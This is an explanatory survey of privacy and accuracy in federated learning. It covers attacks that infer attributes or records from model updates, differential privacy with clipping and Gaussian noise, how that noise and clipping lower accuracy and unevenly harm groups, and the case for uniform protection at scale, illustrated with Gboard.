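# Privacy and accuracy in federated learning: uniform and selective perturbation of model updates

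## Federated learning, what model updates reveal, and how defences alter them

In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each participant, or client, briefly trains the current model on its private data and sends a central server only a model update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates into a new shared model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google has since used it for next-word prediction on Android and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and groups of hospitals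 and banks have used it to train on medical and financial records.

The raw data stays with the client, but an update depends on the data that produced it, and someone who sees the update can sometimes work out facts about the client. The usual defence, uniform perturbation, limits the size of every update to the same bound and adds equally strong random noise to every parameter. Because the noise also obscures what the model should learn, researchers have proposed selective perturbation, which distorts updates unevenly to hide chosen information such as a client's race or age. How much protection this gives up for accuracy is disputed.

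### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the parameters $w_t$, picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them a copy. Client k, with $n_k$ training examples, splits its data into batches. For each batch b it computes the gradient of the loss ℓ, which measures the model's error, and takes a small step against it, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where η is the learning rate. After one or more passes over its data the client holds its own version of the model, $w^k_{t+1}$. It uploads that version or, equivalently, the difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

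$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

In a simpler variant, federated SGD (stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one gradient and uploads it immediately. In federated averaging, each client takes many gradient steps before uploading, because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues used this method to cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

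They also pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. This is true, but it offers little assurance of privacy. They noted in a footnote that if a model represents a text only by the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) states that plain federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

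### Who sees an individual update

An eavesdropper can read a client's update if the client's connection to the server is unencrypted. Encryption prevents this but doesn't hide updates from the server, which has to decrypt them to average them. Most research therefore assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator studies the updates it receives. A malicious server also sends clients altered parameters that make their updates more revealing. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats such tampering as a separate threat, partly because clients can detect anomalies in the model or gradients.

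Other parties see less. A fellow client receives only the successive shared models, but it can subtract one from the next and remove its own contribution to obtain the combined updates of everyone else. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, gives the server much the same view. An analyst who receives the final model sees nothing else. A system can protect clients well against that analyst and not at all against the server, so a privacy claim is incomplete unless it specifies which observer it applies to.

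Google recently changed how it trains models for its Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Only publicly logged programs can decrypt the data, and they do so inside secure hardware whose memory the operator cannot read. Nobody sees an individual update if the hardware is secure, though Daly and colleagues concede that the current generation has known weaknesses. Defences that alter each client's update matter most where a server still receives the updates one by one.

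### What an attacker can infer

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a known record was in the training data. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it on a model that guessed gender from the places people had visited. The gradient of the model's first layer is non-zero only for places that occur in the batch, so the attacker checks whether it is non-zero for every place in a person's profile. When the attacker concluded that a profile was present, this was correct 99% of the time with batches of 100 profiles, but only 62% of the time with batches of 2,000, because a large batch contains almost any combination of places.

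Reconstruction recovers the records themselves. If only one input x activates a neuron in the first layer, the gradient for the neuron's weights is x multiplied by the gradient for its bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x exactly. With a batch, the division normally yields a weighted mixture of all the inputs that activate the neuron. In *No More Guessing* (2026), Diana, Xu and colleagues showed how a malicious server can choose parameters that let it separate these inputs, and recovered all 2,048 income records of a client in 11 rounds. The network was fully connected and the client uploaded a gradient over its whole dataset, conditions that favour the attacker.

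Attribute inference aims to recover only one sensitive attribute, such as the client's gender or accent. One version assumes that the attacker knows every field of each record except one, and tries values for the missing field until a simulated gradient points the same way as the real update. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, found that this attack guessed gender correctly 71% of the time when the model sorted people into classes. When the model predicted a number instead (regression), success fell to 50%, no better than chance, once the client held more than 256 records. Regression models were still vulnerable, because attackers did better by first estimating the model that would best fit the client's own data and then attacking that model.

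### Training an attribute classifier on updates

The version that most selective defences try to defeat needs no knowledge of the client's records. It needs labelled data from other people, and works as follows:

1. The attacker collects public data from people whose attribute is known, for instance voice recordings with the speaker's gender.
2. Starting from the shared model, the attacker plays the part of a client: same architecture, learning rate and batch size, but with one labelled person's data.
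3. The attacker saves the resulting update together with that person's attribute, and repeats this for many people and rounds.
4. On these pairs the attacker trains an ordinary classifier, with the update as input and the attribute as output.
5. The attacker feeds the classifier the real client's update and reads off the guess.

If clients upload their models after several local steps, the attacker divides the total change in the model by the number of steps and the learning rate to get an average gradient. An attacker who knows which defence is used can also apply it to the simulated updates in step 2.

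Melis and colleagues showed early on that model updates can reveal attributes unrelated to the training task. Two parties trained a gender classifier on photographs of faces, and one tried to identify which of the other's batches showed black people. The attack separated the batches perfectly, even though race and gender were practically uncorrelated in the data (−0.005). They attribute this to the lower layers of a network, which form representations of all sorts of features, whether or not the task needs them. Two parties is the easiest case for the attack, and it performed noticeably worse with a dozen. Sending only part of the update gave limited protection. In a test on student reviews, the attack still recovered the author's region rather well from a tenth of the parameters.

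Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, applied the method to models that recognise emotion in speech. They trained the attack on two collections of acted speech and tested it on clients from a third, rotating the roles. The classifier guessed gender correctly 70 to 97% of the time, against roughly 50% by chance. Nearly all of the leak came from the first layer. In one configuration, the attack was 94% accurate using that layer alone, compared with 60% using the second and 51% using the third. Two of the collections contain only 10 and 12 speakers, and the researchers split each speaker's data into ten clients, so these high scores are based on few distinct voices.

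In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) attacked large pre-trained speech recognisers. They fine-tuned Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper on one utterance per speaker and summarised each resulting model by the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of every block of parameters. This reduced Whisper's 244 million parameters to 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages these numbers for each group of speakers and assigns a new speaker to the group with the nearest average. This simple rule distinguished speakers aged 18–24 from those aged 35–44 in 94 to 100% of cases, and native from non-native English speakers in 80 to 100%.

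The attack inferred gender with only 46 to 64% accuracy, although anyone can hear it in a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues suspect that an attribute leaks when the shared model has seen little of it in training, because unfamiliar speech causes larger and more distinctive changes to the model. They tested this by training the shared model on 137 more recordings covering ten accents. The attack's accuracy on each of those accents fell from at least 90% to at most 20%, while accents left out of that training remained easy to recognise. Their explanation would also help to explain why Feng and colleagues found gender so exposed in small emotion models trained from scratch. However, the experimental conditions favoured the attacker. For age and accent, every speaker read the same sentence, and no client's update combined several recordings.

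### Differential privacy, clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

A defence that stops these attacks may still fail against one that nobody has tried. Differential privacy is a guarantee about all of them at once. In the form that McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, brought to federated learning, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

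$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit, such as one person's data. Ignoring the small allowance δ, adding or removing that person changes the probability of any result by at most about a tenth when ε = 0.1. The guarantee is far weaker when ε = 4.6, because the probability can then change by a factor of up to about 100.

To meet the guarantee, the designer first needs the sensitivity of the quantity to be released: the furthest that one unit can move it. Nothing limits the length of a raw update, so the sensitivity has no limit either. Clipping supplies one. Each client shrinks its update to a fixed bound C whenever it is longer than that:

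$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

With C = 1, clipping scales an update of length 5 to a fifth of its size without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 0.6 unchanged. One client can therefore change the sum of the updates by at most C. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent noise to each parameter of that sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = zC, where z is the noise multiplier. A larger z gives a smaller ε.

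Every training round weakens the privacy guarantee, because each new release reveals a little more about the same people. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the moments accountant, which adds up these privacy losses over thousands of steps and gives a much tighter bound on the total than earlier methods.

### Where the noise goes in, and whom it protects

With central noise, the server (or secure hardware acting for it) adds noise once, to the sum. This protects clients against anyone who sees only the result, but not against a server that read the updates beforehand. With local noise, each client perturbs its own clipped update before sending it, as Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) do with motion-sensor data in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*. Clients then need not trust the server, but the total noise is larger. If each of m clients adds noise of standard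 deviation zC, the noise in the sum has √m times the standard deviation it would have under central noise with the same z. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise and only the sum is fully protected.

The definition of "neighbouring" datasets determines what the guarantee protects. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* clips the gradient of each training example, which protects a single record. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues clip the whole update, which protects everything a client holds. This matters for keyboard data, since one person may type the same secret many times. Melis and colleagues noted that client-level privacy limits attribute inference but record-level privacy does not prevent it, because an attribute such as authorship runs through all of a client's records and remains when any one is removed. A third option is to call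 two datasets neighbours when they differ only in the sensitive attribute, which protects that attribute but gives no guarantee for the rest of the data.

### How to measure utility and privacy

Utility is how well the shared model performs its task on unseen data, usually measured by accuracy or test loss. When some classes are rare, researchers often report unweighted average recall, which is the share of each class's examples that the model classifies correctly, averaged across classes. A defence's effect on utility is the difference between the defended model's score and that of the same model trained without a defence.

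For privacy, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correct guesses. By itself it can mislead badly. Women wrote 80% of the student reviews that Melis and colleagues used in one experiment, so an attacker who answers "female" every time, without looking at a single update, is right 80% of the time. The attacker's advantage corrects for this. If a is the success rate and p the share of the commonest value,

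$$\text{advantage} = \frac{a - p}{1 - p}$$

A success rate of 85% is then an advantage of 0.25 on those reviews and 0.70 on a sample with as many men as women. Akarma and colleagues use the same scale but take random guessing as the baseline, which gives the same result when all values are equally common. Melis and colleagues instead reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to one without it. A useless attack has an AUC of 0.5, however common the property is.

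Small test sets are another reason for some caution. The highest gender score in the study by Al-Ali and colleagues, 64%, comes from about 50 test speakers and is only two standard errors above chance.

Guessing the most common value can be too easy a baseline for judging an attack, because an attacker who knows someone's job and home town can often guess other facts from general statistics. *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites work on when attribute inference reduces to such imputation. A model update adds only the improvement over that statistical guess.

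Protection also depends on how many updates the attacker has collected. When Feng and colleagues trained with noise at ε = 1000, a single update revealed much less about gender than it did without noise, but an attacker who combined updates from several rounds could again infer it. At ε of 10 or below, the attack on a single update failed, but the emotion recogniser also performed substantially worse. Even the smallest ε that Feng and colleagues used gives a weak formal guarantee, because they set δ to 0.1, whereas McMahan, Ramage and colleagues had used one in a billion.

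## How clipping and equal noise lower the accuracy of the shared model

When Feng and colleagues added enough noise to stop the attack on their emotion recogniser, the recogniser became much less accurate. Clipping and noise both contribute to such losses. Clipping shifts the point at which training settles, even without added noise. Noise does not shift that point on average, but it moves the model away from it in every round. The noise is proportional to the clipping bound C, so a tighter bound causes more distortion from clipping and less from noise.

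### Clipping bias

Suppose three clients train a model with one parameter, w. Each client's loss is ½(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a. Two clients have a = 0 and the third has a = 9. The gradients are w, w and w − 9, which average to w − 3. Training without clipping therefore settles at w = 3.

If each client clips its gradient to C = 1, the gradients at w = 3 change from 3, 3 and −6 to 1, 1 and −1. Their average is now ⅓ instead of 0, so gradient descent moves w down, away from the joint optimum. Once w is below 1, the first two gradients equal w and are no longer clipped, while the third is still clipped to −1. The three sum to 0 when 2w = 1, so training settles at w = 0.5.

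At 0.5, the third client's loss is 36.1, about twice the 18 it would have at the joint optimum. The other two clients' losses each fall from 4.5 to 0.1, but the average loss rises from 9 to 12.1. If the third client had a = 900 instead of 9, training would still settle at 0.5, because its clipped gradient would still be −1. Privacy requires this limit on one client's influence, but the limit also causes the bias.

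A larger bound reduces the bias. In this example, training settles at C/2 for any C up to 6. At C = 6 it reaches the true optimum, where no gradient is long enough to need clipping. But the noise has standard deviation zC, so raising C from 1 to 6 also makes the noise six times as large. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) describes this as an intrinsic tension between the bias and the variance of the averaged update.

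The example adapts one in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* by Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), who used the values −3, −3 and 9. They also give a case in which clipping stalls training instead of misdirecting it. With two losses centred on −3 and 3, and C = 1, the clipped gradients cancel at every w between −2 and 2. Training can stop anywhere in that interval, although the optimum is 0.

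These are worst cases, and private training often works with a small C. Chen and colleagues explain this by symmetry, since the average clipped gradient never points away from the true one if individual gradients scatter symmetrically around their mean. The amount of progress this guarantees depends on the share of gradients within C/4 of the mean. In the stalled example, the gradients are perfectly symmetric but none are that close to the mean, so no progress is guaranteed. On two real datasets, they found that gradients were asymmetric at the start of training and soon became roughly symmetric. This evidence is only suggestive, because they judged symmetry from random two-dimensional projections, which tend to make high-dimensional data look more regular than it is.

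In federated averaging, a client clips its whole update after many local steps instead of clipping each gradient. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that this works surprisingly well for neural networks even when clients hold different data, partly because several popular architectures produce similar updates on all clients. When updates are similar, clipping shortens their average without changing its direction. The size of the bias therefore depends on how the updates are distributed, not only on the clipping threshold C.

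### Noise and the number of parameters

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d, because its squared length is a sum of d terms that average σ². If each of K clients adds noise of standard deviation zC to its own update, averaging leaves zC/√K on each parameter. If the server adds the noise once, to the sum, dividing by K leaves zC/K. The averaged noise therefore has length

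$$\text{local: } \frac{zC\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{K}} \qquad\qquad \text{central: } \frac{zC\sqrt{d}}{K}$$

The average of the clipped updates is never longer than C, no matter how many clients take part. The comparison below is for a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters and z = 1.

| Clients per round | Length of averaged signal | Length of local noise | Length of central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most C | 100C | 10C |
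| 10,000 | at most C | 10C | 0.1C |

Only central noise with 10,000 clients has a smaller norm than the signal. Multiplying the number of clients by 100 divides central noise by 100 but local noise by only 10.

In an early experiment, reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a next-word model with 10 million parameters on Reddit posts. They used 100 clients per round because they lacked the computing power for 5,000. At z = 1, central noise would have had a length of about 32C. In one of their two private runs, the noise they added corresponds to z = 0.01, which reduces the length to 0.3C. The private models reached just over 18% accuracy, compared with 18.3% without privacy, but ε exceeded their intended limit of 10.

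The shared signal can reach length C only if all updates point the same way. Yan, Kuroda and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?*, measured how closely clients' updates agree without clipping or privacy noise. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on small photographs with 10 clients per round, and estimated how much of each update was common to all clients. In a typical configuration, the common part was only about 15% as long as a whole update. If each client had clipped its update to length C, the shared signal would have been roughly 0.15C. Most of the disagreement came from the random choice of training batches. Making the clients' data much less alike hardly changed the amount of disagreement.

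The model can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction each round, whereas the signal partly accumulates. After T rounds, a steady signal of length C has moved the model by TC, while noise of length 10C has moved it by only about 10C√T. The two are equal after 100 rounds, and after that the signal is larger. But more rounds also reveal more about the training data. According to a theorem from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that Chen and colleagues restate, the noise variance in each round must grow in proportion to the number of rounds to keep ε the same. The accumulated noise then grows as fast as the signal, so in this simple picture extra rounds do not improve the ratio of signal to noise.

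In *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025) derived a noise level below which a client's loss should still fall after one step. This limit shrinks roughly as 1/√d. They also trained three image networks of 89,000 to 11.2 million parameters on three clients. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ per parameter made almost no difference, noise at 10⁻³ raised the final loss, and noise at 1 or more kept the models from converging.

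Their limit is conservative, however. It includes the factor √d because they allow for noise that points directly against the client's gradient, but random noise in a million dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Its component along the gradient has standard deviation σ regardless of d, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. To a first approximation, then, noise doesn't change the loss on average, and the average increase comes from the curvature of the loss.

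### Curvature and the cost of a noisy step

Suppose a step leaves the model at w plus random noise ξ, with standard deviation s on each parameter. For small noise, the loss is approximately

$$L(w+\xi) \approx L(w) + g^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top} H\, \xi$$

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when only parameter j changes. On average the term with g is zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. In the last term, products of noise on two different parameters also average zero, and only the squares remain, each with average s². The expected rise in the loss is therefore

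$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\xi)] - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2 \sum_j H_{jj} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The sum of the diagonal entries, tr(H), is called the trace.

In a model with two parameters whose curvatures are 100 and 1, noise with s = 0.1 produces an expected rise in loss of ½ × 0.01 × 101 = 0.505. The first parameter accounts for 0.5 of this, so removing the noise from the second would reduce the rise by only 0.005. Uniform perturbation adds the same noise to both, so nearly all the harm comes from noise on the parameters that the task depends on. Some selective defences are based on this imbalance.

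If the server applies the average update at full size, s is zC/K for central noise and zC/√K for local noise. The expected rise in loss per round is then z²C² tr(H)/(2K²) for central noise and z²C² tr(H)/(2K) for local noise, which is K times as large. Yan and colleagues proved a closely related result for the case where each client drops random blocks of its update. When clients choose the blocks independently, averaging divides the rise in loss due to curvature by exactly the number of clients.

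The trace also shows when the √d arithmetic is a good guide. If the loss curves equally in all directions, tr(H) is proportional to d, and the rise in loss is ten times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters. If most of the additional parameters barely affect the loss, they add little to the trace, and the length of the noise overstates the harm. Both cases assume small noise, and a disturbance of 10C or 100C may move the model well outside the region where the approximation holds.

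Noise also forces the model to learn more slowly. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) applies the same expansion to a whole training step with learning rate η. If G is the true gradient, ḡ the expected private gradient and Σ the covariance of its randomness, the expected improvement is

$$\eta\, G^{\top}\bar g \;-\; \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\bar g^{\top} H \bar g + \mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)\right)$$

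With the best η, this equals $(G^{\top}\bar g)^2$ divided by twice the bracket. If the noise term tr(HΣ) is nine times as large as the other term in the bracket, even a step with the best η achieves only a tenth of the improvement possible without noise. Training then needs more steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

A little noise can occasionally help. Noise raises the loss most where the loss is sharply curved, so it steers training towards flatter regions, and models from these regions often do better on new data. Yan and colleagues list additive noise among the methods with this effect. Accuracy on unseen data may therefore fall less than the training loss would lead us to expect.

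### Lower bounds for convex problems

Researchers have proved that no differentially private algorithm can entirely avoid these reductions in accuracy on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and every local minimum is also a global one. Theorists usually also assume that the loss has a maximum slope L and that the best parameters lie within a known distance R of the origin, as *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) does. They also want δ to be far below 1/n for n people, because an algorithm with a larger δ could publish the complete data of a few of them and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

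Under such assumptions, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved a lower bound for central privacy, where a trusted party sees the raw data. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm there is a dataset of n records on which its average loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

$$LR \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon n}\right)$$

They also gave algorithms that match this up to logarithmic factors. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright studied local privacy, where each person randomises their own data before sending it. For ε up to about 1, the unavoidable excess in this setting is of order √d/(ε√n), which is √n times as large.

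With a million parameters, ε = 1 and 10,000 people, the central expression is 0.1 and the local one is 10. These match the multiples of C in the last row of the table above because both calculations depend on the same ratios, √d/n and √d/√n. A value above 1 means that, in the worst case, the algorithm does no better in order of magnitude than choosing parameters arbitrarily. Reducing the local value to 0.1 would take 100 million people.

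The theorems assume a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. The bounds hold for a worst-case dataset, which the proof for the central case constructs so that all d parameters matter equally. A network whose loss depends mainly on a few directions may do much better. The bounds also apply to loss rather than accuracy, and a classifier's loss can rise without changing which class it ranks first. Finally, they apply only to differentially private algorithms. A selective defence without that guarantee can achieve a lower loss than the bounds allow, but it also gives up the protection against attacks that haven't been tried.

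### When clients hold different data

The three-client example had only one parameter, so clipping could only change the size of each client's update. With more parameters, clipping can also change the direction of the average. Suppose two clients have the updates (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (5, 0.5), points about 6° away from the first axis. Clipping to C = 1 shortens the first update to (1, 0), so the average becomes (0.5, 0.5), at 45°. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this can happen because clients clip locally, without access to the global gradient.

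*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) divides the loss from clipping into an error in the average update's size and an error in its direction. A larger learning rate can make up for an average that is too short, though it also enlarges the noise, but it can't correct an average that points the wrong way. Clipping preserves the average's direction when clients hold similar data, because it shrinks their updates by similar factors. If their data differ, it shrinks some updates far more than others, which can change the direction.

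Noise can also make clients differ from one another. In *PrivateFL*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with privacy for single records at ε = 2. Privacy lowered accuracy by 1.2% when all the data was in one place and by 12.5% when 100 clients each held a share and added their own noise. The data was equally distributed among the clients, so differences in the data can't explain the gap.

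Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to differences that the noise creates between clients. They measured how far the clients' training losses diverged over the rounds, and found that the divergence grew as ε fell. Local noise causes divergence because every client adds different noise and clips different random samples. Central noise is the same for all clients, but clients with different data amplify it differently during local training. When the clients' data was similar, central noise added little divergence.

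The comparison of 12.5% with 1.2% doesn't isolate this effect, because each of the 100 clients had to hide single records among a hundredth of the data, which requires more noise relative to the signal in any case. Better evidence comes from a remedy aimed at the differences between clients. Adding it to an existing private method improved accuracy by 5.7% at ε = 8 and by 22.5% at ε = 2, where the noise was stronger.

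### Who bears the loss

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were among the first to measure these differences, mostly in centralised training. In one test they cut the number of training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Without clipping or noise, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With both, at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

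With clipping but no noise, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the drop appeared only when clipping and noise were combined. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were at first more than four times as long as those of the common digits. Clipping cut these gradients the most, and there were too few of them to average out the noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed the same pattern for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for tweets in African-American English.

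In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's federated case, the Reddit model, adding privacy barely changed overall accuracy, but the private version did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did much better for users with very small vocabularies, because it tended to predict the most popular words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that simple texts produce small updates, which are not clipped and reinforce one another, while complex texts produce large updates, which clipping shrinks. Part of the gain for small vocabularies is an artefact of preprocessing, which replaced emojis and rare words with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

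Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out which groups lose most. They split the expected loss of a group after one private step into the loss without privacy, a term for clipping and a term for noise. The noise term is the curvature formula again, with the trace computed on that group's data alone. For a simple linear classifier, an example's contribution to the trace is proportional to

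$$\lVert x \rVert^2 \left(1 - \sum_k f_k^2\right)$$

where x is the input and $f_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to class k. With two classes, the bracket is 0.5 for an example at 50:50 and about 0.02 for one at 99:1. Noise therefore does about 25 times as much harm to the undecided example, if the inputs are equally large. The clipping term depends mainly on the length of a group's gradients, which tends to increase with the size of its inputs.

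Tran and colleagues differ from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov on how much a group's size matters. Tran and colleagues found that size was not a prime factor in their experiments once they took gradients and inputs into account. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's data also contains an exception to the pattern that small groups lose accuracy. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of nature photographs, yet the private model classified them well. Both findings make sense if rarity harms a group mainly because the model learns it poorly, leaving it with long gradients and uncertain predictions. A rare group that is easy to recognise would then lose little accuracy. However, the theorem about clipping assumes a convex loss, and the experiments used fairly small models.

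Al-Ali and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar accents are easy to infer because they produce larger and more distinctive updates to a speech model. Clipping shortens large updates the most. If their explanation is right, the clients whose attributes are easiest to infer are often the ones that lose the most accuracy under uniform protection.

### Losses measured on medical images

In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared 20 federated methods on 22 medical datasets. They tested 11 of the methods with noise on two of the datasets, HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions) and OrganMNIST (small scans of abdominal organs). Each of the five clients added Gaussian noise to the parameters it sent. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the methods.

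| Method | Skin, no noise | Skin, scale 0.01 | Skin, scale 0.1 | Organs, no noise | Organs, scale 0.01 | Organs, scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.55 | 77.55 | 66.75 | 82.00 | 80.29 | 63.23 |
| FedBN | 77.30 | 76.70 | 54.15 | 80.19 | 80.22 | 55.70 |
| GPFL | 78.50 | 68.60 | 52.95 | 83.14 | 77.90 | 51.94 |
| SplitFed | 78.50 | 78.25 | 79.01 | 83.83 | 82.47 | 83.00 |

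Mao and colleagues call the noise scale ε, but a larger value means more noise, the opposite of ε in differential privacy. They describe the test as a simulation of differential privacy, but it has no clipping step, so the sensitivity has no limit and the results carry no formal privacy guarantee. The figures show how well the methods tolerate noise, but they can't be converted into an accuracy at a given level of privacy.

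The skin results are worse than they look, because about two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a program that always answers "mole" is right about 67% of the time. At the higher noise scale, federated averaging did no better than that, and FedBN and GPFL did considerably worse. The noisy model had still learned something, since its AUC was about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The organ dataset is more evenly balanced, so the fall of almost 19 percentage points there is more informative.

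FedBN and GPFL are methods for clients whose data differ from one another. FedBN keeps each client's normalisation layers local, and GPFL trains shared and client-specific features together. Both matched the accuracy of federated averaging when no noise was added, but fell far below it at the higher noise scale. Mao and colleagues suggest that noise disrupts the client-specific parts that such methods rely on.

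SplitFed's accuracy hardly changed. In this method, the clients train only the first layers of the network and the server trains the rest. Mao and colleagues think that this split confines the noise to the clients. If so, the noise reaches only part of the model, and SplitFed's high accuracy doesn't show that it gives the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Five clients are also very few for noise of this kind. ResNet-18, the network in this benchmark, has about 11 million parameters. If five hospitals each wanted to protect their entire dataset at z = 1, the averaged noise would be about 1,500 times the clipping bound if they added it locally and 670 times if the server added it. Protecting single patient records is more realistic for them, because the noise then has to hide one record among thousands instead of one hospital among five.

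## The case for protecting everything equally and reducing the cost

The lower bounds on accuracy loss shrink as more people take part in training, so defenders of uniform protection treat the loss as a problem of scale and engineering rather than a reason to protect less. Their main evidence comes from Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training and launch of more than twenty language models with formal privacy guarantees, and concludes that private training is practical for anyone with a large enough system and enough data.

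### What a uniform guarantee covers

Differential privacy is defined without reference to particular attributes or assumptions about the attacker, so the guarantee holds whatever an attacker is looking for. A selective defence requires a list of attributes to hide, and it's hard to know which ones belong on it. Al-Ali and colleagues could infer age and accent from updates to speech models but could barely infer gender, a result few people would have predicted.

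Privacy losses also add up in a known way. Many analyses use a variant of the definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which measures the loss by a single number ρ. One release with Gaussian noise costs ρ = 1/(2z²), where z is the noise multiplier, and the costs of successive releases add. A client that takes part in k rounds with independent noise therefore has a total of k/(2z²). The total converts to the usual ε by

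$$\varepsilon \approx \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

For ρ = 0.81 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ this gives about 9.5, and a tighter calculation gives 8.9. An attack's success rate on one defended update does not allow a similar calculation, since Feng and colleagues' attacker did better by combining several updates.

Later computation can't weaken the privacy guarantee either, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Gboard's Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases, reuses the models that predict the next word, so it has the same guarantee without further noise.

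### Larger cohorts

The simplest remedy is to raise K, the number of clients per round, which reduces the averaged central noise, zC√d/K. An operator can then keep z fixed and get less noise, or raise z along with K and get stronger privacy for the same noise. Xu and colleagues tested the second option on more than three Gboard language tasks, comparing 500 clients per round at z = 0.54 with 6,500 at z = 7, which have nearly the same z/K. The larger cohort produced final models that were about as good or slightly better.

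A larger cohort calls on each client more often, which costs some privacy. If N clients take turns over T rounds, each takes part in about TK/N of them. With independent noise and a fixed ratio c = z/K, each client's total is

$$\rho \approx \frac{TK}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{2c^2K^2} = \frac{T}{2c^2 N K}$$

Doubling the cohort still halves ρ, and so does doubling the population or halving the number of rounds. The population size limits how low ρ can go. With about a million devices and 6,500 per round, a device has to return after at most 153 rounds, so it participates roughly 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues consider strong guarantees difficult to reach under these conditions.

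### Secure aggregation with shared noise

Central noise doesn't stop the server from reading individual updates, so operators can combine it with secure aggregation. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum. Clients also exchange fragments of their secrets so the others can remove the leftover masks if a client disconnects.

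The masks work on integers, so clients must convert their updates. In the Gboard version that Xu and colleagues describe, a phone clips its update, multiplies it by a large constant, rotates it randomly to spread its length over all coordinates, and randomly rounds each coordinate to a neighbouring integer. Rounding can make the update slightly longer, so the privacy calculation uses a bound a little above C. In this version the server adds the noise after aggregation, so it still sees the exact sum.

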